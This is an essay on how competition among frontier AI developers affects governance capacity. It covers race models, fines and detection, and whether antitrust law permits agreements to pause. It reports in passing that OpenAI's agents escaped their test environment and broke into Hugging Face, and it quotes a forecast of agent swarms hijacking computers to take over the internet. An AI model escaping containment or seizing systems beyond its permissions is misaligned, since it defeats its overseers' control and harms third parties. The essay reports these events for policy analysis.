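# Designing competition rules for AI developers that preserve the capacity to govern them

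## How competition can weaken the institutions that govern it

AI developers compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power. Competition rules are the laws, standards and agreements that set what developers may and may not do to get ahead of each other. Some are old and general, like the ban on price fixing. Others apply only to AI, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Competition among developers can make it harder to write these rules, check whether companies follow them and act against those that do not. Agreements among developers to compete less can also make these tasks harder.

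On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to only one measure regardless of what others did, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Altman promised the same. Amodei's plan makes limits on speed depend on coordination across the industry and later between governments. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), Altman had told OpenAI's staff that week that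 the company might slow down together with other developers, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree.

A company that slows alone expects to lose customers and investors to those that carry on, but if all slow together, each keeps roughly its place. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability then available, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It adds that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. An authority that could order every developer to slow at once would remove most of the competitive penalty for slowing. A single company does sometimes hold back, though. *OpenAI is begging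 for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier work after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The six parts of governance capacity

Governance capacity is a public authority's ability to make rules and have them followed. It has six parts, and everyday regulation offers a plain example of each:

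- information: a food inspector can enter a kitchen and read its temperature logs;
- expertise: an aviation authority employs engineers who can follow a manufacturer's calculations for a new wing;
- legal authority: a statute allows a medicines agency to take a drug off the market;
- independence: a minister cannot dismiss an official for opening a case against a party donor;
- time to act: a building inspector sees the foundations before the builder covers them;
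- usable sanctions: the fine for dumping waste exceeds the cost of lawful disposal, and the regulator can collect it without closing the town's only employer.

Oversight needs information, expertise and the power to impose penalties, and a surplus of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. Amodei compares embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who would work inside each developer, to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place in banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator who can only report a breach brings information and expertise, but someone else has to impose the penalty. Karpf is right about that, although Amodei also asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company,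 which would add legal authority.

### How rivalry wears capacity down

The loss of time is the easiest effect to see. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observed that AI models could hardly program four years before and now did most of the programming at the leading developers. Political institutions move more slowly. After Congress stalled on cybersecurity, President Obama issued an executive order in 2013, but the federal antitrust agencies did not publish a statement until 2014 to reassure companies that they could share information about attacks. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) holds up this sequence as a model for AI. Amodei's September essay estimates that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might become able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Amodei runs an AI company and is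 worried about this risk, and his forecast may be wrong. But a regulator who took it seriously would have less time to act than the cybersecurity statement took.

Competition accounts for only part of the speed of AI development. A lead of a few months is worth a lot of money, so developers have reason to release early, and a rule about a particular test can be out of date on the day it takes effect. But Amodei attributes the acceleration since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, so a single developer with the same tools and no competitors might also move faster than its regulator.

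Companies also hold back information. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, how its staff trained them and what went wrong in testing. Rivals could copy the methods, and customers might leave after hearing about the failures. Altman said in the interview with *Fortune* that OpenAI's most advanced models, which were still unreleased, were so powerful that the company needed to do more safety work before going further. A regulator would want to act on that kind of fact, and outsiders should not have to wait for an executive to mention it in an interview. Even honest executives would have a commercial reason for secrecy, because the first company to disclose its failures could lose customers to rivals that keep quiet.

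Competition for staff draws experts away from public authorities. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and developers bidding for them push pay beyond what a civil service can offer. When a developer hires an official, the authority loses a specialist and the developer gains someone who knows how the authority works.

Companies can also shape the rules by spending money on politics. A company that does not lobby risks being bound by rules that a competitor helped draft, so even a developer that favours regulation has reason to pay lobbyists to influence the details. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, wrote in a post quoted by Curi and colleagues that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Bores is a party to this dispute, and his claim needs evidence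 for each company. If it holds, such lobbying weakens the legislature's independence and, with it, the legal authority that the regulator receives.

Lastly, developers can use competition between jurisdictions to weaken rules. A developer that dislikes a rule can threaten to launch its product or build its data centres elsewhere, and a government that wants the investment may soften the rule before anyone makes the threat. US officials themselves cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei partly agrees, writing that if democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. The size of the lead therefore limits how much time a regulator can take. Developers are among those best placed to estimate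 that lead, but those that want to go faster have an interest in calling it small.

### When the rivals cooperate

Competition also helps regulators in some ways. With several developers in the market, an authority can compare their test results, consider what each reports about the others, and bar one unsafe product without depriving the public of the technology. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. That strategy requires more than one developer, whether or not it has worked as hoped.

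An agreement among the leading developers can take these advantages away. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to restrict competition among themselves, usually over prices or output. The leading AI companies could instead agree to slow down, which would preserve their ranking and spare each of them the cost of catching up. Since they have most of the expertise, they would also draft the safety standard, and they could write into it tests and paperwork that a newcomer cannot afford. The regulator would have no dissenting company to consult and would adopt the draft. This would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Brookings described the risk in 2024, when it asked how to make sure that collaboration on safety does not mask an anticompetitive alliance.

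People who otherwise agree on little were suspicious of the September proposals. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would show "just another bid for regulatory capture". The industry had asked for an antitrust exemption, a statute that would lift antitrust liability for defined conduct, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

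*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed on 18 September. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their filing does not prove that there is a cartel, but it does show why sincerity is a poor test for rule designers to use. Companies that honestly fear their own products could still shut out newcomers and leave customers with worse products. The suit may also lead other executives to say less in public, because the plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

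### Antitrust law, standards bodies and self-regulatory organisations

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, prohibits agreements and conduct that suppress competition. In the United States its core is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. Later statutes added control of mergers. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing between rivals, without proof of harm, and judge most others by their actual effects. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. The European Commission and national authorities enforce similar prohibitions in the European Union's treaties. AI developers can talk to each other about safety without necessarily breaking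 these laws, but agreeing on when to release a product can be illegal.

A standards body writes technical standards through a set procedure of drafting, comment and voting. Such bodies have produced five generations of mobile standards, which let a phone from one manufacturer connect to a network built by another. Most committee members work for competing companies, which brings in knowledge that no ministry has but also gives the companies a chance to favour their own designs. A standard usually binds nobody by itself, but it gains force when a law refers to it, a buyer requires it in a contract or a court uses it to decide whether a company took proper care.

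A self-regulatory organisation enforces rules on its own members, with or without a public authority above it. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that examines firms, fines them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA. Similarly, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets standards for electricity companies to prevent blackouts, and a federal energy regulator oversees it. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if needed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Such a body can provide expertise that a government lacks, but if the public authority above it is weak or absent, it can also help its members organise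 and run a cartel.

### The ordoliberal argument

The idea that private competitors can undo the order they compete in is much older than AI. Its best-known theorists are the ordoliberals, a group of economists and lawyers that formed around the economist Walter Eucken and the jurist Franz Böhm at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s. They had Germany's cartels in mind. In 1897 the country's highest civil court ruled that cartel agreements were valid contracts, so members could sue another member for undercutting the agreed price. Cartels spread through German industry. Böhm saw the consequences firsthand in the 1920s as an official in the cartel section of the economics ministry.

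Their argument starts from freedom of contract. Companies need it to compete, but they can also use it to agree not to compete, and a state that enforces every agreement will enforce those too. A competitive market is therefore a legal order that somebody has to choose and maintain. Böhm called this choice an economic constitution. In a 1932 essay, Eucken added that economic power brings political power. Organised industries obtain tariffs, subsidies and protection, and the state grows with each concession while losing the ability to refuse the next one. Eucken considered this expanding state weak. *Principles of Economic Policy*, published in 1952 after his death, proposes a state that breaks up or limits powerful economic groups and shapes the rules of the market, but does not direct what is produced. An independent monopoly office, answerable only to the law, would apply the rules.

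If this argument is right, competition needs an authority that private companies cannot overpower, and that authority stays strong more easily when no company or group of companies is too powerful. Damage to either can spread to the other, so it is a mistake to assume, as people often do, that a country gets more competition by having less government. The argument also gives a reason to distrust a market whose rules the leading companies designed, even if they meant well.

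Eucken and Böhm do not explain convincingly how a state already weakened by interest groups could become strong enough to break those groups up. Critics have long suspected that a state strong enough to ignore industry might also ignore voters. Eucken and Böhm wrote for a national economy, in which one legislature could bind all the important competitors, so their work offers less guidance to a government whose strictest rule may allow a foreign company to take the lead. They also did not face an industry in which the regulated firms understand the product far better than anyone in public service.

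The hardest gap to close is that the Freiburg school worried chiefly about too little competition, while the employees who signed the July statement worry about too much competition on speed. Eucken did allow the state to intervene where competitors' accounts leave out the damage they do to others, and gave the destruction of forests as an example. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model to stay ahead fits that description well enough. But a regulator cannot tell from the principle which part of the competition to restrain, or how to restrain it without protecting the leading companies.

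## Deciding which kinds of rivalry to limit

Developers compete on price, quality, research, release dates and influence over lawmakers. A rule that limited all of this competition would create the cartel that critics fear, so a designer has to identify the harmful kinds. Mathematical models of technology races help because they show why a developer that would rather be careful may still skip precautions.

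### A race without a regulator

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

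The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has a less safe AI, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

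s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. So does a smaller µ, which means that skill counts for less and cutting corners for more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
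|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team can then judge when neglecting safety will help it win. A team that knows it is weak gives up safety to stay in contention. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes few precautions if the second team is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

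Taken literally, the model implies that the teams should merge and keep their capabilities secret. A regulator would then lose the chance to compare developers and much of the information it needs. But the case for secrecy assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, while the leader slows down out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this game, because a firm can build a larger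 lead before its rival notices.

Real developers watch each other's releases and respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's game is the better guide to disclosure. One weakness is that both firms in the game know how large the risk is, whereas real developers disagree about it. A developer that thinks the risk is low will race even if its rival would gladly slow down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This game is far removed from the decisions of a company board, but it suggests that a regulator should watch the developers in second and third place as closely as the leader.

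### Which races are worth stopping

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, treat careless development as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

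- each company trusts the others to be careful;
- all of them gain a lot if everyone is careful;
- a careful company loses little if the others are not;
- a careless company gains little when the others are careful;
- all of them lose a lot if everyone is careless.

Fines and legal liability work mainly on the last two. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from reaching the market early. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that latecomers do better in many markets. A developer in such a market has less reason to rush.

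Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem. The companies would all prefer a truce, but their customers are better off without one. A developer's wish to escape a form of competition is therefore no reason to limit it. Whoever designs the rules has to ask who is harmed if the competition continues. If the public is harmed, as it is when developers skip safety tests, there is a case for a limit. Askell and colleagues add that companies can stop competing on how little they spend on safety and still compete in research and development.

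### Two developers and a fine

An example shows what a rule has to achieve. Developers A and B each decide whether to run safety checks before a release. The numbers are illustrative profits in arbitrary units.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A earns 40, B earns 40 | A earns 10, B earns 60 |
| A skips | A earns 60, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If B checks, A earns 40 by checking and 60 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 10 by checking and 30 by skipping. Skipping earns A 20 more either way, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 30, although each would have earned 40 if both had checked. Trust does not solve this, because A would still earn more by skipping even if it were certain B would check.

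Now suppose a regulator has probability p of catching a developer that skips checking, and fines it F if caught. Skipping then earns an average of 60 − pF against a careful rival and 30 − pF against a careless one, so checking earns more only if pF exceeds 20. With a fine of 50 and a detection probability of 0.5, the expected fine is 25. Against a careful rival, skipping earns 35 and checking earns 40. Against a careless rival, skipping earns 5 and checking earns 10. Both developers therefore check, and neither is fined.

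If the detection probability falls to 0.3, the expected fine is only 15. Skipping then earns a developer 45 rather than 40 if the other complies, and 15 rather than 10 if the other also skips. Both developers therefore skip again, even though the law has not changed. Each now expects to earn 15, which is less than the 30 it would earn with no rule at all. The rule deters skipping only when the detection probability is above 0.4. A regulator that cannot raise the probability above 0.3 could instead raise the fine above 67, if the legislature allowed it and the developer could pay.

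Detection can fall from 0.5 to 0.3 without the repeal of any law if developers hire away the inspectors, withhold test results or release models faster than anyone can examine them. The regulator's finances can also lower it. In the model in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), effective regulation costs the regulator money, while the regulator benefits whenever people adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales. A regulator in that position may inspect less than the rule requires.

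The example also shows why developers might lobby against a rule they support. Suppose the rule works and A wins an exemption. A skips and earns 60 instead of 40, while B, still bound by the rule, earns 10. B can then raise its earnings from 10 to 30 by winning an exemption too. Each developer therefore does better by seeking an exemption whatever the other does, for the same reason that each did better by skipping. But if both are exempt, or if enforcement fails for everyone and nobody pays fines, each earns 30, which is 10 less than under the working rule.

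Real developers are unequal, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain some restraint without fines. The table also leaves out the public, who may suffer most when a developer skips a check.

### Where a common rule has to bind

Setting a minimum safety standard for the wrong company can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for use in medicine. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

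In the simplest version of this model, suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns each company 1, and adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.5 and the product reaches 1. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. The developer can choose to add nothing, because the specialist must then supply the whole 0.9 or leave the market. The developer saves 0.25 in costs and loses only 0.1 in revenue, and the product is less safe than it would be with no rule. A minimum of 0.5 for the developer would prevent this. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen minimums for both companies can leave both better off, since each can rely on the other to do its part.

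That model has only one general-purpose developer, so it does not cover a race between several. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research to make models more capable. Each wants to be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all three have at stake, but each takes only its own loss into account.

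Gan set the model to match a scenario in which the race takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. A limit on capability research that binds all three developers lengthens the race to 69 months and cuts the probability to about 6%. If only one developer keeps to the limit, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. One developer's restraint thus achieves 27% of the reduction that a common limit would.

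Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also helps less than it could. When Gan raised every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the developers responded by racing harder, and the probability of catastrophe fell only to about 54%. That is still a large improvement, so minimum safeguards would be worth having even if nobody could agree on a speed limit.

The 75% starting probability is an assumption taken from a scenario. If Gan starts from 25%, the common rule lowers the probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule also nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. Every developer in the model obeys the rule without inspection, although the two-developer example suggests that securing obedience is the main difficulty. Gan's results are good evidence that a rule for all developers works better than restraint by one,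 but weak evidence about how strict the rule should be.

### What to limit and what to leave free

A rule can act on at least five kinds of rivalry:

| What the rule limits | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards, through a required minimum | Developers no longer gain by skipping tests or security | Fixed tests go out of date, and the cost can keep small firms out |
| Secrecy, through required disclosure | The regulator sees problems early, and rivals can trust each other more | Reports can expose trade secrets or dangerous findings |
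| Early release | Testers get time, and anyone can see a breach | The public waits for useful products, while risky work inside the company continues |
| Fast growth in capabilities | The limit slows the race itself, including unreleased models | Progress is hard to measure, the current ranking may freeze, and foreign rivals may carry on |
| Political spending | Lawmakers and regulators depend less on the industry | The limit restricts political speech, and money can move to trade associations |

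Rules should first limit rivalry that weakens minimum safeguards. Competition to skip tests has no public benefit worth preserving, and a regulator can check whether a developer ran a test far more easily than it can judge how fast the developer is progressing. Work by Laufer and colleagues suggests that the minimum must apply both to frontier developers and to the companies that build on their models.

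Disclosure makes the other limits enforceable. To address the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found, developers could report in detail to the regulator, which would tell the public whether each one had kept within the limits, without ranking them. A developer needs to know that its rival has not cheated, but it does not need to know how close behind the rival is.

Limits on release dates and limits on capability growth cover different dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and a later release date would not have stopped them. A limit on capability growth could cover that kind of work, but someone has to measure the growth. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, yet a developer with better methods can get more out of the same chips, and an inspector would have to tell research apart from serving customers. A speed limit also protects whoever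 is ahead when it begins, so it is best reserved for specified dangers and given an end date. A public authority should impose it, because a private agreement to the same effect could be illegal (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

The exemption game gives a strong reason to limit political spending, but how far the law allows such limits varies by country. Canada bans corporate donations to federal parties. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that the government may not restrict companies' independent spending on elections. A designer there has to rely more on requiring developers to disclose their lobbying and on rules about officials who leave for industry jobs.

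Developers should stay free to compete on price. Price pressure may lead them to cut safety budgets, but a minimum safety standard addresses that directly, whereas an agreement on prices would make customers pay more with no guarantee that any of the extra money went to safety. Developers should also stay free to compete on quality, since reliability is part of what customers pay for. When a particular capability is dangerous, such as helping someone build a weapon, a rule can restrict that capability and leave the rest of the product alone.

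Developers should also remain free to pursue and publish research ideas, apart from findings that would directly help an attacker. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. That will not happen, because companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Sharing safety work is more realistic. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, and pooled computing power for safety research, and argues that developers could do all three while still competing on products.

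### Can rivalry raise standards?

If competition rewarded safety, developers would need fewer rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the fullest case for his "race to the top". He argues that when a company adopts good practices and publishes its safety research, it puts pressure on others to follow. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company does more to improve other companies' practices but also speeds up the whole field.

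The mechanism is believable, though the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company. It should work best when job candidates and customers can see the practice and care about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds something similar in a model of companies that build competing products on another company's AI. Competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the developer of the underlying AI, which is the position frontier developers are in, may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work.

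Competition can weaken companies' own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information showing that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

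There is a reasonable argument for the clause, since strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. The conditions also prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards without disclosing it. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and a promise to keep stronger safeguards than a rival means little if the rival has almost none. Such a clause can allow the least careful developer to lead others to lower their standards.

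In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has no clause about rivals, but it states that the older framework remains in place. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework after its Astra model came close to the most serious level of cyber capability. OpenAI also paused frontier work and introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. It therefore became stricter without waiting for its rivals, but it did so after the Hugging Face breach, which may explain the decision better than competition over safety does.

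Anthropic's promises to pause have also come to depend on what its rivals do. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By June, Felstead reports, it was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. It argued that pausing alone would only change who was in front. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he called a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

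Anthropic's reasoning fits the two-developer example, where a developer that checks alone earns 10. It also counts against the idea of a race to the top. A promise to pause was among the most demanding a developer could make, and if other companies had felt pressure to match it, Anthropic would have had less reason to withdraw it. Altman did soon match Anthropic's September promise to admit embedded evaluators, but that promise requires a developer to give up some privacy rather than risk losing the lead, as a pause does.

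Competition can therefore spread safety practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, but a designer should not rely on it to spread those that slow a developer down. Those need a rule that binds every frontier developer. Until there is one, lawmakers could at least stop companies from deciding on their own to invoke a clause like OpenAI's. A developer that wanted to lower its safeguards because of a rival would have to notify the regulator, which would check the claim and investigate the rival before any safeguards were lowered.

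## What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

If a statute orders every frontier developer to run a test or to stop work at a specified point, the developers do not break antitrust law by obeying. Without such a statute, any arrangements they make with each other must satisfy section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both laws permit many kinds of joint safety work but are much less likely to permit an agreement to build or sell less, even one made for good reasons.

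### How an American court decides

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that slows down on its own does not break it, and neither do several companies that each slow down after watching the others. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff needs facts pointing to an agreement, not just parallel behaviour. But a court can infer an unsigned agreement from messages and meetings. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that even the consumers who sued the leading developers in September 2026 do not object to each company deciding on its own to slow down.

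A single promise can include both steps a company can take alone and steps that require an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead (2025) points out that OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help, which would create an agreement.

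Once there is an agreement, the court chooses a test for whether it is legal. Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals are illegal without proof that the companies have market power or that anyone suffered harm. Price fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output usually fall under this rule, and so do some group boycotts. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition.

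*Antitrust Law's Per Se Rule* (Hovenkamp, 2026) compares two agreements among three computer technicians in a city that has thousands. If the three agree only to raise their prices, their customers will go elsewhere. Such an agreement can be profitable only if its members control the market, so a court loses little by condemning it without measuring their market power. If the three instead form a partnership and share a building, staff and equipment, a common price may be part of running a better business, and the court has to look at the whole arrangement. Lawyers call an agreement "naked" if it restrains competition and no joint project accompanies it.

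A restraint is "ancillary" and escapes the per se rule if it serves a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. The classic example is an English case of 1711, *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the area it served. The court upheld the promise, since nobody would pay much for a bakery if the seller could reopen across the street. Developers that test each other's models could likewise promise to keep what they learn confidential. A promise not to train larger models would be harder to defend as part of the same project, because the developers can test together while training continues.

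Under the rule of reason, as the Federalist Society's *NCAA v. Alston and the Future of Antitrust* describes it, the plaintiff must first show that an agreement harms competition. The defendants can then answer that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement. Suppose four developers jointly build a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and agree to release nothing until the test is ready. They might argue that customers will trust tested models more. A plaintiff could reply that each developer could release its harmless products in the meantime and test only its most capable models.

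*Antitrust Leading Case* (2021), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that the Supreme Court agreed in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) that antitrust law does not require defendants to use anything like the least restrictive means. The case concerned limits on what colleges may give student athletes, and the colleges still lost. A court will therefore not strike down a safety agreement between AI developers for being slightly broader than necessary, but a general freeze is hard to defend if a limit on one dangerous capability would be enough.

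### Public safety as a defence

The main obstacle to an agreement to slow down is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers, and its code of ethics banned competitive bidding. Clients were supposed to choose an engineer by reputation and discuss the fee afterwards. If a client asked for a price first, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and, if that failed, withdraw.

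The society defended the ban on safety grounds. It argued that engineers who had to underbid each other would spend less time on careful calculation, and that contracts would go to the lowest bidder regardless of skill, so that bridges and buildings would endanger the public. The trial judge made no finding on whether any of this was true. The Supreme Court agreed that the judge did not need to, and called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, and competitors could not reopen that decision by arguing that competition was dangerous in their trade. Despite its name, the rule of reason considers only an agreement's effect on competition.

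The Court held that the engineers' safety argument was legally irrelevant, whether or not it was correct, and later cases have followed that ruling. In 1990 the Court condemned a boycott by lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington and wanted higher fees, although better pay might well have improved the defence their clients received. In *Alston*, the Court cited the engineers' case when it told the colleges to take their plea for special treatment to Congress.

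Lawyers disagree about how far this applies to agreements on AI safety. In June 2026, Felstead argued in Lawfare that courts seem unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. An anonymous antitrust expert went further in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The expert objected to any test that weighs safety benefits against harm to competition, writing that the 1978 decision arguably rules out such a test and that the antitrust agencies lack the expertise to apply it. Another expert in the survey thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation. Most respondents opposed a special antitrust exemption.

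A narrower reading starts from the Court's concession in the 1978 opinion that ethical rules can promote competition. The Court left the society free to propose a rule aimed at deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, went further in a separate opinion, objecting to any suggestion that every professional rule with an overall anticompetitive effect was illegal. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court sent back a ruling against dentists' limits on advertising because the limits might have protected patients from misleading claims. Patients cannot easily judge dental work, so a rule that gives them more reliable information can make competition work better.

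O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, applies this idea to AI. A professional body, comparable to the American Medical Association, would forbid its members from building unsafe AI. O'Keefe thinks there is a respectable argument for judging such a rule under the rule of reason if it addresses a market failure and does not directly affect prices or output, but he does not predict that the rule would survive. AI researchers also have no licensing body like those of doctors and lawyers, and a ban on building a class of products looks very much like a limit on output.

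Catastrophic AI is arguably unlike a badly designed bridge. Felstead notes that most of the people at risk are not party to any sale, so a court might be more lenient towards a pause triggered by a failed safety test. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, also allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might overcome the courts' resistance to agreements that restrain innovation. He still expects such a private pact to fail because, he argues, profit-maximising companies will choose the pace that earns them the most, which will almost certainly be slower than the pace that is best for the public.

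The narrower reading is convincing for tests and disclosure. Customers cannot easily tell whether a model is safe, so a shared test lets developers compete on safety with results instead of promises. But the reading fits catastrophic risk badly, because it recognises only benefits to customers choosing between products. The main reason for a pause is to protect everyone, including people who never buy any AI. The more developers rely on the danger to outsiders to justify a pause, the closer they come to the engineers' failed argument.

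### Four agreements in rising order of risk

The table compares four agreements that developers might make. Its predictions assume that the developers include most of the leading companies and that no statute protects them.

| Agreement | What each developer still decides alone | Likely US test | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
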